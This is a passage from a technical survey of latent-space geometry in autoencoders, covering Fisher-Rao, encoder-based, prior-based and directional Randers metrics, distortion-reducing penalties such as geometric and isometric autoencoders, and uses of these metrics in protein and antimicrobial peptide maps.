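Nobody needs the Fisher-Rao matrix in closed form. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and for nearby latent points it is approximately ½ΔᵀMΔ. For a small number s and the latent axes i and j, the entries of the metric follow as

Mᵢᵢ ≈ 2 KL(s eᵢ) / s²,

Mᵢⱼ ≈ [KL(s eᵢ + s eⱼ) − KL(s eᵢ) − KL(s eⱼ)] / s²,

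where eᵢ is a unit step along axis i and KL(Δ) compares the distributions decoded at z and z + Δ. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.1, a step of 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.005, and 2 × 0.005 / 0.0001 is 100, as it should be. A two-dimensional map needs three divergences per point.

Geodesics come from minimising the sum of the KL divergences between neighbouring points on a curve. When two neighbouring points decode to the same distribution, their KL divergence is zero, so the result converges as the steps get finer. The sum that Yang and colleagues minimised kept a noise term in that case.

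The approximation can fail when the divergence has no formula and must be estimated from random samples. In a model of human walking, whose outputs are distributions over the directions of 26 bones, some of the matrices estimated this way had a negative determinant near the edge of the data, where the map changes most. A Riemannian metric always has a positive determinant, and the magnification factor is undefined when the determinant is negative.

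### Four decoders, with and without regularised uncertainty

*Pulling back information geometry* compared the two metrics on images of the digit 1, using two Gaussian decoders for each. One decoder had the regularised uncertainty described earlier, and the other used an ordinary network for σ. The two metrics gave similar maps and geodesics with regularisation, but neither gave a sensible geometry without it.

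The comparison relies on looking at four shaded maps with a few geodesics each. According to the paper's appendix, the decoder's mean came from a single linear layer, so its slopes are the same everywhere. Under the expected metric, only changes in σ could then bend a path, so σ was almost bound to matter. The experiment does not show how the two metrics compare when the mean is strongly curved.

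Another test placed noisy points on a circle in latent space and attached untrained decoders with five kinds of output distribution. Most geodesics followed the circle, but some failed to converge with Bernoulli outputs, which give the probability θ of a yes. The paper suggests that its regularisation, which sets θ to ½ away from the data, was too weak there. One reason is that, under the Fisher-Rao metric, going from complete certainty (θ = 1) to complete uncertainty (θ = ½) has a length of at most π/2, or 1.57, per output, whereas a Gaussian's σ can rise without limit. This restricts how much length uncertainty can add to paths that leave binary data. The paper identifies calibrated uncertainty as its largest practical hurdle.

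### A metric from the encoder

The Jacobian of a large decoder takes a lot of computation, and the encoder of a VAE already contains related information. It assigns each data point xᵢ a Gaussian cloud with a mean and a covariance matrix Σᵢ. Chadebec and Allassonnière (2022), in *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders*, take the inverse Σᵢ⁻¹ as the metric at the cloud's centre. A narrow cloud means that small latent steps matter for the reconstruction, so steps there are long. Between the centres, the metric is a weighted sum,

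G(z) = Σᵢ ωᵢ(z) Σᵢ⁻¹ + λI,

where the weight ωᵢ is 1 at centre i and fades with distance, and λ is a small constant. (A factor that makes λ vanish extremely far from the origin has no practical effect.)

Chadebec and Allassonnière argue that this approximates the pullback metric, since under certain assumptions Σ⁻¹ = JᵀJ + I. For the trough decoder at a = 1, JᵀJ has diagonal entries 5 and 1, so Σ⁻¹ has entries 6 and 2, and the clouds have widths of 0.41 and 0.71. The ratio between the two stretches falls from 2.24 to 1.73. The identity matrix comes from the prior and gives a step some length even in directions that don't affect the decoder's output.

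The derivation assumes narrow clouds, a Gaussian decoder with a specific fixed noise level, a piecewise linear decoder and an encoder that has reached the optimum of the training objective. The usual encoder can also only produce clouds aligned with the coordinate axes, so the equation cannot hold exactly where JᵀJ has nonzero off-diagonal entries. Even if it holds at the encoded points, the weighted sum determines the metric between them, and the metric shrinks to λI in empty regions. With λ = 0.01, a unit step there has length 0.1, so crossing an empty region again adds little length to a path.

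The illustration with rings and disks avoids this by not using geodesics. Chadebec and Allassonnière trained a VAE on binary images of rings and disks of various sizes and thicknesses. In the two-dimensional latent space, the two classes wrapped around each other. Straight lines between latent points crossed areas that decoded to meaningless shapes, while the curves that Chadebec and Allassonnière plotted stayed among the data and decoded to clean rings and disks. Those curves minimise the integral of 1/√det G, so they favour areas of high magnification, which a shortest path would avoid. The integral also leaves out the curve's speed, so in principle a curve could cross an empty area very quickly and add almost nothing to the integral.

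The shading in this example estimates where the data are, and the paper's stronger evidence supports that use. Chadebec and Allassonnière generated images by drawing latent points with probability proportional to √det G and scored them with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). For handwritten digits, the score was 8.5, against 40.7 for points drawn from the prior and 13.1 for points from a mixture of ten Gaussians fitted to the latent cloud. These scores provide little evidence about whether distances under G are right.

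### A metric from the prior

Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf (2021), in *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric*, replaced the fixed Gaussian prior with a learned density ν(z), which is high where encoded data lie. In d latent dimensions their metric is

M(z) = (αν(z) + β)^(−2/d) I,

with positive constants α and β. Its magnification factor is 1/(αν + β), which is low among the data and high in empty regions, so ordinary geodesics stay near the data. Because M is a multiple of the identity, the indicatrix is a circle everywhere and the metric cannot show that one direction is stretched more than another.

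The prior-based metric is faster to use and more stable than the VAE's expected metric. On digits encoded in up to ten dimensions, the solver failed on more than a quarter of the geodesics under the expected metric, whose variance network gave very high values at some of the encoded points. The prior-based metric stayed stable. Fitting a statistical model that needs many geodesics took two hours with the expected metric and 10 minutes with the prior-based metric.

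The two metrics can produce very different geodesics. Arvanitidis and colleagues sampled points from a wavy surface and added a ball of extra, noisier points in the middle. Geodesics under the prior-based metric went through the ball because the density was higher there, while those under the expected metric went around it because the decoder was more uncertain there. The paper describes its own prior-based metric as misleading in this case.

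The prior-based metric also depends on the choice of latent coordinates, which pullback metrics were meant to avoid. With one latent dimension and negligible β, M is 1/(αν)². Stretching the axis by a factor of two halves the density, which doubles the length of a unit step. The distance between any two points in latent units also doubles, so all lengths quadruple. Stretching only part of the axis would change which points are close. The covariance metric is less affected because the encoder's distributions stretch with the axis, and this cancels the increase in distance, apart from the λ term.

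### One shade, opposite meanings

High magnification marks empty space on some of these maps and well-observed data on others, and one research group has produced both kinds. In Chadebec, Mantoux and Allassonnière (2020), *Geometry-Aware Hamiltonian Variational Auto-Encoder*, the network learns the inverse of the metric together with the rest of the VAE. The inverse is large near the data and falls to λI far away, so the metric is small near the data and large elsewhere, the reverse of the 2022 version.

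The table below gives magnification factors for one latent dimension and a decoder whose mean has slope 1. In this example, σ is 0.1 among the data and 1 throughout the empty region, and the encoder's clouds are 0.1 wide. The remaining constants are chosen for illustration, with α = 1, ε = λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, and with h, ν and the learned part of the inverse metric equal to 1 among the data.

| Metric | Among the data | In the empty region |
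|---|---|---|
| VAE's expected metric | 1 | 1 |
| Ambient metric that grows away from the data | 1.0 | 10 |
| Fisher-Rao metric | 10 | 1 |
| Encoder covariances (2022) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Learned inverse metric (2020) | 1.0 | 10 |
| Learned prior | 0.9 | 10 |

A strongly shaded band between two clusters could mean that a gap separates them, that a few precisely measured points lie there, or that the decoded images change quickly there. Readers can tell which from the metric's formula, but not from the colour bar alone. As a quick check, they can compare the metric's values at the encoded points with its values far from all of them.

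### A metric with a preferred direction

Every metric so far gives a path the same length in both directions. In November 2026, *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* dropped this property to model processes that run one way, such as plant growth. A Randers metric adds a directional term to a Riemannian length:

F(v) = √(vᵀGv) + ω·v,

where v is a latent step and ω an arrow that may vary from place to place. The arrow has to be short enough for F to stay positive. If G is the identity and ω points left with length 0.5, a unit step to the right has length 0.5 and one to the left 1.5. The indicatrix is an ellipse shifted to one side, reaching 2 units to the right of the point and 0.67 to the left. Shading by the magnification factor of G cannot show this, so a map needs arrows as well.

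The method learns ω from images that carry a score, such as the size of a tumour. At each encoded point, a small network is trained to find a direction that separates neighbours with higher scores from those with lower ones. A second network sets the strength of ω from the share of neighbours the direction sorts correctly, so 90 per cent gives a strength of 0.8 and 50 per cent gives zero. The images don't have to follow the same individual over time.

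One test used artificial head scans in which the area of a dark ellipse stood for tumour size. The scores below are rank correlations between the position along a path and the ellipse's area, where 1 means that it always grows and 0 that there is no trend:

| Base metric G | Between two images: symmetric | Between two images: Randers | Beyond one image: symmetric | Beyond one image: Randers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
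| Straight-line distance | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Local spread of latent points | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| Encoder covariances | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Pullback metrics at encoded points, blended | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The directional term usually leaves the shortest path between two given images unchanged. The paper proves that if ω is the gradient of some function, this term adds the same amount to every path between the same endpoints. When extrapolating from a single image, the symmetric metrics produce no trend, while the Randers versions nearly always show growth, with the ellipse's area rising by 86 per cent on average for the straight-line base metric. Photographs of growing komatsuna plants gave similar results.

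The starting conditions explain part of that contrast. The Randers paths started almost exactly along the learned direction of growth, while the symmetric ones started in random directions. The test therefore does not separate the benefit of the metric from the benefit of starting in the right direction. The method also requires scores that rank all images in a single order, and both datasets had scores that could be determined from the image.

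In the symmetric columns, straight latent lines preserved the order of tumour sizes far better than geodesics under the covariance-based metric (0.94 against 0.46). The blended pullback metrics scored 0.96, although they should behave much like the covariances if Σ⁻¹ = JᵀJ + I holds well. On the plant photographs, the blended pullback metrics scored only 0.44 and the covariances 0.42, while straight lines reached 0.98. The blending and its constants may account for some of these differences, but a metric that approximates the pullback metric to save computation needs its own test on each dataset.

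## Showing and reducing distortion in two-dimensional maps, 2020 to 2026

Most of the metrics described so far correct the distances measured on a finished plot but leave the plot itself distorted. From 2020, several groups added a penalty to the training objective that makes the decoder stretch the latent space more evenly, so that ordinary distances, angles or areas on the plot are more reliable. In *Geometric Autoencoders*, Nazari and colleagues combine such a penalty with two ways of drawing the remaining distortion.

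### Coloured points and a grid of ellipses

The first drawing, a determinant heatmap, colours each data point by the determinant of JᵀJ (the square of the magnification factor) at its latent position. Earlier maps shaded the whole background, but Nazari and colleagues argue that area distortion matters most where there are data. Colouring only the points also stops readers from interpreting the decoder's extrapolations into empty regions. The drawback is that the space between clusters gets no colour.

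To set the colours, Nazari and colleagues take the logarithm of each determinant, divide it by the average logarithm over the plot and subtract 1. As written, this formula makes the colours depend on the size of the latent coordinates. For example, two points with logarithms of 1 and 3 get the values −0.5 and 0.5. Shrinking the plot to half its width and height raises both logarithms by 2.77 and changes the values to −0.21 and 0.21, although the data haven't changed. If the average logarithm is negative, the point with the lower magnification gets the higher value. Subtracting the average instead of dividing by it would avoid both problems.

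The second drawing is a regular grid of indicatrices covering the convex hull of the encoded data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. They are all shrunk by the same factor to keep the long ones from overlapping, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. As before, a small ellipse marks high magnification. A long, thin one means that the map exaggerates distances along its long axis.

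### What the drawings revealed

The clearest test used a dataset with a well-known shape. Nazari and colleagues sampled 100,000 points from the Earth's land surface, excluding Antarctica, and trained autoencoders to reduce their three coordinates to two. In the map from a plain autoencoder, trained on reconstruction error alone, North and South America each look bigger than Eurasia and Africa combined. Yet the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error was half that of the autoencoder with the new penalty. The decoder shrinks the Americas back to their proper size, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the distortion. The heatmap did reveal it, by showing that the decoder strongly expands the crowded area containing Europe, Russia and Africa. The ellipses there were also smaller than those over North America.

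On handwritten digits, the plain autoencoder's plot gives the digit 2 about as much space as all the other digits together, and several of those crowd into a small region. The heatmap again showed that the decoder expands the crowded region and contracts the 2s. Nazari and colleagues traced the star shape typical of such plots to the start of training, when all latent points sit close to the origin. Some classes then move outwards while others stay behind. The size of a class on such a plot therefore depends more on how the training run unfolded than on how varied the images are.

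Third, an autoencoder trained with UMAP's objective draws compact, well-separated clusters, but the diagnostics suggest that the gaps between them are wider in the map than in the data. The heatmap showed this at the borders of the clusters, and the ellipses showed that the decoder contracts the empty space between them. The evidence from the borders is stronger because no data constrain the decoder in the empty space.

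The new layout also revealed an error in a widely used dataset of about 68,500 blood cells. The cells formed suspiciously regular patterns in the geometric autoencoder's plot that were invisible in UMAP's. The patterns disappeared when Nazari and colleagues reprocessed the original measurements, so the earlier preprocessing, not biology, had produced them.

### A penalty for unequal area

The penalty is

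L = Var[log det(JᵀJ)],

the variance of the log determinant over the data points in a training batch. Nazari and colleagues multiply it by 0.1 and add it to the reconstruction error. In the trough example from the first section, with the decoder (a, b, a²), the determinant is 1 + 4a². For points at a = 0, 0.5 and 1 it equals 1, 2 and 5, and the variance of the logarithms is 0.43.

The logarithm makes the penalty independent of the plot's overall scale. Doubling the width of the plot divides all three determinants by 4, which subtracts 1.39 from each logarithm and leaves the variance at 0.43. Without the logarithm, the network could lower the variance just by enlarging the plot, since that shrinks every determinant.

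A penalty of zero means that equal areas on the page decode to equal areas of the decoder's surface. Unrolling the trough achieves this, but so does a much worse layout. Suppose we keep a and multiply b by √(1 + 4a²). The unit square becomes a wedge 1 wide, with its height growing from 1 to 2.24. The wedge and the surface both have an area of 1.48, but the surface unrolls into a rectangle measuring 1.48 by 1. At a = 1 and b = 0, the indicatrix has half-axes of 0.45 and 2.24, although the heatmap is uniform. Hauberg's swirl, which changed some distances from 1 to 1.77, also preserves area, so its penalty is also zero.

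In practice the shapes of the indicatrices improved as well. The condition number of the metric, its larger eigenvalue divided by its smaller one, measures shape. Its square root is the indicatrix's length divided by its width. On the handwritten digits, the average condition number was 2.5 for the geometric autoencoder, 3.6 for the UMAP autoencoder, 10.1 for an autoencoder that preserves the data's topology and 100 for the plain autoencoder, where it varied enormously. One possible reason for the better shapes is weight decay, a mild penalty on large network weights that all these models use. Nazari and colleagues prove that, for a linear autoencoder with the best possible reconstruction, minimal weights give the same result as principal component analysis (PCA), whose indicatrices are identical circles. There is no such guarantee for a deep network.

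### Seven methods on five datasets

Nazari and colleagues then asked whether the new plots are better by standards that don't involve the metric. They used two image datasets and three of gene activity in single cells, and scored seven methods on six measures. Three measures are local, such as the share of nearest neighbours that stay neighbours, and three are global, such as the rank correlation between distances in the data and on the page. The table gives each method's average rank over the five datasets, where 1 is best:

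| Method | Nearest neighbours | Rank correlation of distances | Average over all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric autoencoder | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Topological autoencoder | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| UMAP autoencoder | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| UMAP | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| PCA | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| t-SNE | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Plain autoencoder | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The geometric autoencoder ranks first because none of its scores is very weak. It leads only on the two measures that compare point densities, and ties with the topological autoencoder on one of them. Someone who cares mostly about preserving neighbours would choose the UMAP autoencoder or t-SNE. UMAP and t-SNE also separate the known classes more clearly than the geometric autoencoder, so a biologist looking for cell types may reasonably prefer them, as long as nobody treats the gaps between classes as meaningful distances.

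Reducing distortion does not always raise these scores. When Nazari and colleagues applied the penalty to a convolutional network on the digits, the average condition number fell from 14.6 to 2.5, but the share of neighbours preserved also fell, from 19.5 to 18.9 per cent, and the rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The penalty also increased training time on the digits from 24 to 39 minutes.

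### Preserving shape as well as area

Equal area is the weakest of several possible aims, which Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2022) arrange in a hierarchy in *Regularized Autoencoders for Isometric Representation Learning*. An isometry preserves all lengths, so the metric M is the identity matrix everywhere. A scaled isometry preserves lengths up to one common factor, as a street map does, so M = cI with the same c everywhere. A conformal map, such as the Mercator projection, preserves angles but lets c vary from place to place. An equal-area map only keeps the determinant of M constant.

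The strictest aim is an exact isometry. *Isometric Autoencoders* (Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman, 2020) picks a random unit latent direction u at each training step and penalises (‖Ju‖ − 1)², where J is the decoder's Jacobian. If every unit direction keeps its length, the metric M must be the identity. Multiplying J by one vector takes much less computation than building the whole Jacobian. A similar penalty on the encoder pushes it to project each data point orthogonally onto the decoder's surface. Without the encoder penalty, the learned surface grew extra parts away from the data.

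Gropp and colleagues tested their isometry penalty by laying a triangular grid on the latent plane and dividing the decoded length of each edge by its length in the plane. In a perfect isometry, every ratio is 1. For a sheet bent into an S, the standard deviation of the ratios was 0.03 with the penalty and 1.85 without it. For a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, it was 0.02 with the penalty and 1.63 without it. On photographs of objects turning on a turntable in even steps, the isometric plots showed separate rings with fairly even spacing, while UMAP put the rings of three objects on top of each other. UMAP and t-SNE separated the classes better on digits and clothing, but Gropp and colleagues doubt that an isometric plot should separate classes strongly, because two similar digits from different classes can be closer in pixel distance than two dissimilar ones from the same class.

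Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Flat Latent Manifolds with VAEs*, aimed only for a scaled isometry, which preserves distances up to a constant factor. Their flat-manifold VAE penalises the squared difference between the metric M and c²I, where c² is the average diagonal entry of M over the batch. They also applied the penalty between data points by evaluating M at a random position on the line through each pair of encoded points, sometimes slightly beyond either end.

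Chen and colleagues' test images of a pendulum form a closed loop with a gap in the middle. An unregularised model gave strongly uneven distances near the centre of the plot. With the penalty, lines of equal distance around a point became nearly round, even across the middle, so distances are measured straight through the gap instead of around the ring. They wanted this because they needed distances between categories that no chain of data points connects. But such distances come from the penalty's requirement of even stretching, and the data neither support nor contradict them. The penalty of Nazari and colleagues applies only at the data points, so it does not directly constrain the gaps.

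Lee and colleagues found a flaw in the flat-manifold penalty. Doubling the size of the plot divides M by 4 and the penalty by 16, so the network gains by enlarging the plot even if the distortion stays the same. Their replacement divides the eigenvalues of M by their average over the whole batch before comparing them with 1. For two latent dimensions the penalty is the average over points of

(λ₁/λ̄ − 1)² + (λ₂/λ̄ − 1)²,

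where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues at a point and λ̄ is the overall average. It is zero only for a scaled isometry, and enlarging the plot has no effect on it.

They also report that requiring an exact isometry damages reconstruction, and that adjusting the weight of the penalty does not fix this. A fixed scale can be harmful in a VAE because the prior pulls the latent points into a cloud a few units across, while images may be tens of units apart in pixel distance, so the model could not satisfy both the prior and the isometry constraint. On handwritten digits and on motion capture, their VAE had less distortion than the flat-manifold VAE at every level of reconstruction error.

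Their second idea avoids the trade-off by leaving the trained autoencoder unchanged. A separate invertible network relabels the latent coordinates and is trained only to reduce the distortion. Latent distances are arbitrary because the coordinates can be relabelled in this way without changing the reconstructions, and the method uses that freedom to choose better distances.

They also tested whether straight-line distances were then more meaningful by searching for faces with shared attributes, such as smiling. The models had 128 latent dimensions and no access to the labels. Of the five closest matches, 60.5 per cent had the right attribute with an ordinary VAE, 66.0 with the flat-manifold VAE, 72.0 with the new penalty and 79.0 with the relabelling added. A model trained on the labels reached 82.5. When only the closest match was counted, however, the relabelling lowered the score from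 82.5 to 75.0.

The scaled isometry remains in use. *LEGO* (2026) applies it to a two-dimensional map of humanoid robot designs, and *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization* (2025) applies it to the encoder together with a term for topology. The next section covers *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, which adapts flattening to gene counts.

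### Preserving angles and reading curvature

Couéraud, Sunkara and Schütte (2025), in *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization*, ask only for angles. They divide the eigenvalues by their average at the same point, not over the batch. In two dimensions, their penalty is the average of

(λ₁ − λ₂)² / 2(λ₁ + λ₂)²,

which is zero when every indicatrix is a circle, whatever its size. The average of the two eigenvalues, c = (λ₁ + λ₂)/2, is called the conformal factor. Where the penalty is zero, c equals the magnification factor and a short step in any direction is stretched by √c.

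The trough shows how differently the three penalties judge the same surface. The table uses the points a = 0, 0.5 and 1 with b = 0. In the fan, the unrolled sheet's long side s becomes a radius eˢ and b becomes an angle:

| Layout of the trough | Equal-area penalty | Scaled-isometry penalty | Conformal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.09 |
| Unrolled sheet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
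| Wedge | 0 | 1.99 | 0.20 |
| Fan | 5.93 | 1.53 | 0 |

A conformal plot makes it possible to compute the curvature of the decoder's surface from c alone. The formula for the scalar curvature is

S = −(1/c) Δ log c,

where Δ adds up the second derivatives along the two axes. For the fan, c is 1/r² at distance r from the centre, and the formula gives zero everywhere, as it should for a bent but unstretched sheet. For the standard conformal map of a sphere of radius 1, where c = 4/(1 + r²)², it gives 2 everywhere, which is correct.

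To avoid second derivatives of a network, Couéraud and colleagues link each latent point to its nearest neighbours and replace Δ with a weighted sum of differences between the point's value and its neighbours' values. On a Swiss roll, this correctly gave a curvature of about zero except at a few points on the boundary. The test is weak, however, because an error in sign or scale doesn't show up when the true curvature is zero. The formula as printed would give a sphere negative curvature, since at a peak the sum of differences is positive while Δ is negative.

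The results on shape are also preliminary. The average condition number fell from 7.0 for the plain autoencoder to 5.0 with the conformal penalty on the Swiss roll, and from 4.0 to 3.2 on celebrity faces. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeating a run gave different values. A penalty for exact local isometry did better than the conformal penalty on the Swiss roll (4.4) but worse than no penalty on the faces (4.6), although the paper describes it as consistently better than the plain autoencoder.

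### Matching distances without the decoder

All of these penalties act on the decoder's behaviour close to each point, so they don't directly control where distant clusters sit relative to each other. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (Cheret, Létourneau and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the squared differences between pairwise distances in the map and those in a reference version of the data, using all pairs within each training batch. The reference may be the raw data, a PCA of the data with many components, distances along the data estimated from a neighbour graph, or even a layout drawn by hand. The method needs no Jacobian, so training takes about as long as for a plain autoencoder.

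If the reference is a t-SNE or UMAP plot, the encoder learns to reproduce it. On new data points, the correlation between distances in the copied layout and distances in the original was at least 0.96. The decoder, trained alongside the encoder, gives the layout a Jacobian, so one could draw indicatrices on it.

A more demanding test places ten small spheres inside a large hollow one in a high-dimensional space. PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and a plain autoencoder all scattered the small spheres outside the large one. Matching the raw distances put them inside, with a visible gap around them. With a PCA reference, this took about 80 components, because the first components describe the large sphere. The correlation with the true distances was still only 0.51.

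Cheret and colleagues also compared nine autoencoders on fifteen datasets. These are average ranks for five of them, where 1 is best:

| Method | Correlation of distances | Preservation of loops | Average over six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold-matching autoencoder | 2.60 | 4.73 | 3.52 |
| Topological autoencoder | 3.73 | 6.73 | 4.60 |
| Geometric autoencoder | 6.40 | 3.13 | 5.04 |
| Isometric autoencoder | 5.87 | 3.13 | 5.77 |
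| Plain autoencoder | 7.33 | 3.67 | 5.79 |

The geometric autoencoder beat the topological one in its own paper but loses to it in Cheret and colleagues' benchmark, which uses different datasets, measures and tuning. They warn that their own method's lead on distance correlation is partly built in, because its objective is nearly the same quantity. The benchmark compares distances in the map with straight-line distances in the data space. When their method instead used distances along the data as its reference, it unrolled the Swiss roll and scored lower as a result. Decoder penalties are designed to preserve distances or areas along the surface, so such a benchmark is likely to undervalue them on curved data.

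The matching also gives no information about how the decoder stretches the plot. Removing the decoder altogether left the layouts' scores unchanged on every measure, including a distance correlation of 0.743, compared with 0.568 for a plain autoencoder. Interpreting the plot through the decoder therefore still requires a heatmap and a grid of indicatrices.

### Why some distortion always remains

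Even an ideal network could not make every plot faithful. Lee cites Gauss's Theorema Egregium, by which a map that preserves lengths also preserves a surface's intrinsic curvature. Because the page has zero curvature, a decoder that is a scaled isometry can only produce surfaces with zero curvature, such as the trough and the Swiss roll, which are bent sheets. On a sphere of radius 1, a circle drawn at a distance of 1 from the pole has a circumference of 5.29, while on a flat page it has 6.28. A map with the right distances from the pole therefore makes that circle 19 per cent too long.

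A flattening penalty on curved data leads either to some remaining distortion or to a surface that is flatter than the data and fits them less well. Gropp and colleagues observed the first effect on a sphere with an opening, where the spread of their edge ratios was 0.07, about three times as large as for the two bent sheets. In a related result, Syrota and colleagues prove that straight-line distances on the page can be the same for all equally good models only if the surface those models learn has zero curvature.

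A map that preserves only area or only angles is easier to achieve. The wedge construction works for any smooth patch of surface, since one can keep one coordinate and rescale the other until the areas match. Any smooth patch of surface also has a conformal layout, but this fails in general for three or more latent dimensions. A map of a curved surface cannot preserve both area and angles, because it would then be a scaled isometry.

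What a plot should show depends on the aim of the training. On an equal-area map the determinant heatmap is nearly uniform, so the indicatrices are essential. On a conformal map the indicatrices are circles, so the heatmap alone is enough. After training with a scaled-isometry penalty, a plot should include both the heatmap and the indicatrices to show how much distortion is left. A comparison of two models should divide each determinant by a typical value for its own plot, such as the geometric mean, and use the same colour range for both plots.

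These drawings also miss some errors, because they compare the page with the decoder's surface and not with the data. The two-dimensional PCA plot of the Earth dataset has identical circles everywhere and a uniform heatmap, even though it puts New Zealand on top of Italy. The PCA surface is a flat plane through the globe, and the plot represents that plane without distortion. A third plot, with each point coloured by its reconstruction error, would show where the surface misses the data.

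## Reading proteins and cells through the metric, 2022 to 2025

Biologists often make a latent plot because they do not yet know how their proteins or cells are related. They cannot check a new map of cells against known labels, as with images of digits, or a known shape, as with the Earth. They can still compare the map's distances with outside evidence, such as an evolutionary tree, cells collected on another day or a laboratory test.

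### A family tree in a protein map

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma (2022), in *Learning meaningful representations of protein sequences*, mapped the β-lactamases, a family that includes the enzymes bacteria use to destroy penicillin. They aligned the sequences so that corresponding positions share a column, then trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on them. The decoder outputs a probability for each amino acid in each column.

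The plot is a star whose arms largely match phyla, which are broad groups of organisms. To see whether the star reflects evolution, Detlefsen and colleagues used standard software to infer a family tree for 200 of the sequences and reconstruct their ancestral sequences, which they passed through the encoder. The tree's branches mostly followed the arms, although a few phyla were split between opposite sides of the centre. A straight line between two arms crosses a region with no sequences.

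An ordinary decoder was often more confident in that empty space than among the data. A distribution over amino acids has no separate σ to raise, so they blended the decoder's probabilities with equal ones:

p(z) = α(z) p_dec(z) + (1 − α(z))/C,

where p_dec is the trained decoder's output and C is the number of options at each position. The weight α is close to 1 near the encoded data and falls to 0 away from them.

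For distances, they represent each amino acid as a list of zeros with a single 1. The squared distance between two such lists is 0 if the amino acids match and 2 if they differ. If two latent points give option d the probabilities a_d and b_d, the expected squared distance at that position is

2(1 − Σ_d a_d b_d).

This is above zero even between a point and itself, unless the decoder is certain. With 21 options (20 amino acids and a gap), it is 0.38 if one option has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, and 1.90 if all the options are equally likely. Every part of a path through empty space is therefore long, as it was under the rule of Yang and colleagues.

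Detlefsen and colleagues also multiply each step's contribution by its length on the plot, which makes the sum converge as the steps get finer. In that limit, neighbouring points have nearly the same output, so only the decoder's uncertainty and the distance on the plot still count. The path search has the same emphasis, since it starts from the shortest route on a grid weighted by uncertainty and refines it with only ten optimisation steps. The curves in the plot are therefore best read as routes through places where the decoder is confident, and their lengths, unlike those under a pullback metric, depend on the latent coordinates.

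Such routes suit a star-shaped layout, because a path between two arms runs through the centre, much as a path on a family tree runs through a common ancestor. Across 500 pairs, geodesic distances correlated better with evolutionary distances than straight-line distances did, mainly at short to medium range. Straight-line distances in a transformer model's representation hardly correlated with evolutionary distances. The evolutionary distances were calculated by a separate method but from the same sequences, so the two can share errors. Geodesic distances also varied less when the VAE was retrained five times. After each set of distances was scaled to the same mean, their average standard deviation was 0.11, against 0.23 for straight-line distances.

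The paper includes a simpler alternative to geodesic distance, the average number of amino acids that differ between sequences decoded at the two endpoints. Geodesic distance tracked this count reasonably well, so someone who only needs to measure how different two proteins are can compute the count from the decoder without finding a geodesic.

### What a path between two proteins can show

Detlefsen and colleagues also followed a geodesic between two subclasses of the enzyme, A1 and A2. The decoded amino acids changed at sites that earlier research had already linked to the difference between the subclasses. For example, a cysteine disappeared at position 77, and aspartic acid replaced asparagine at position 136. This agreement supports the decoder but is little evidence for the path, since a straight line has the same two endpoints. Along the straight line, one set of probabilities changes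 evenly into the other, while the geodesic has a distinct transition where uncertainty rises. No experiment on intermediate proteins shows which path is closer to what occurs in nature.

Data preparation can also distort such a map. Researchers often build an alignment around one protein of interest and delete the columns where that protein has a gap, which removes more information about its distant relatives than its close ones. When the protein of interest came from A1, the model reconstructed 14 A1 enzymes much more accurately than 13 A2 enzymes. This difference was hard to see on the latent plot, and realigning the full sequences reduced it.

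Following a path through a protein map is not a reliable way to reconstruct ancestral sequences, according to a later test by Gorstein, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Ancestral Sequences Cannot be Accurately Reconstructed via Interpolation*. They simulated evolution on known trees, so they knew every ancestor's true sequence. They trained VAEs on the sequences at the tips of each tree, estimated each ancestor's latent position from those of its descendants, and decoded that point. They compared the results with those of standard software, which infers ancestors from the same sequences and tree using a model of how amino acids replace one another. The software was more accurate at every depth. It was also more accurate when positions in the protein influenced each other, which the software ignores and a VAE could in principle learn.

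The main problem was the compression, not the latent positions. Distances on the map correlated with evolutionary distances, and the estimated latent positions were fairly close to the true ones. But in the simulations with interacting sequence positions, a VAE with 20 latent dimensions made more errors than the standard software even when it encoded and decoded the true ancestor. Gorstein and colleagues did not use geodesics, but a better path would probably not have closed this gap.

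### Designing peptides that kill bacteria

More than 10³² chains of up to 25 amino acids are possible, and only a small fraction act against bacteria. *PepCompass* (2025) uses the pullback metric to search for these antimicrobial peptides in the latent spaces of existing models. In two of these models, moving in some latent directions did not change the decoder's output. A random walk under the metric needs the inverse of the matrix JᵀJ, which does not exist in that case.

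To fix this, the method keeps, at each point, only the directions that the decoder stretches by more than a chosen factor κ. If the decoder stretches three directions by 2, 0.5 and 0.001, setting κ = 0.01 keeps the first two. The number of usable directions can vary across the map, so the method recalculates it at every step of a walk.

The metric measures lengths using the Euclidean distance between the decoder's tables of probabilities, which have one row per position in the chain. Substituting one amino acid for another changes one row, a distance of √2. Inserting an amino acid at the front of a ten-letter chain shifts all the others along and can change eleven rows, a distance of √22, or about 4.7. The metric therefore favours substitutions over insertions and deletions, which are more likely to change a peptide's structure. The paper acknowledges that a measure based on biology might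 do better.

The Jacobian can also be used to propose specific mutations, since each usable direction raises some probabilities in the table and lowers others. If one direction favours K over T in the peptide GTP and another favours C over P, the candidates are GTP, GKP, GTC and GKC. The metric can therefore be read in terms of which amino acids a small step would change, which a latent plot alone does not show.

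The team compared three kinds of path between 300 pairs of known active peptides. They decoded the points along each path and counted the peptides that a separate model predicted to be active:

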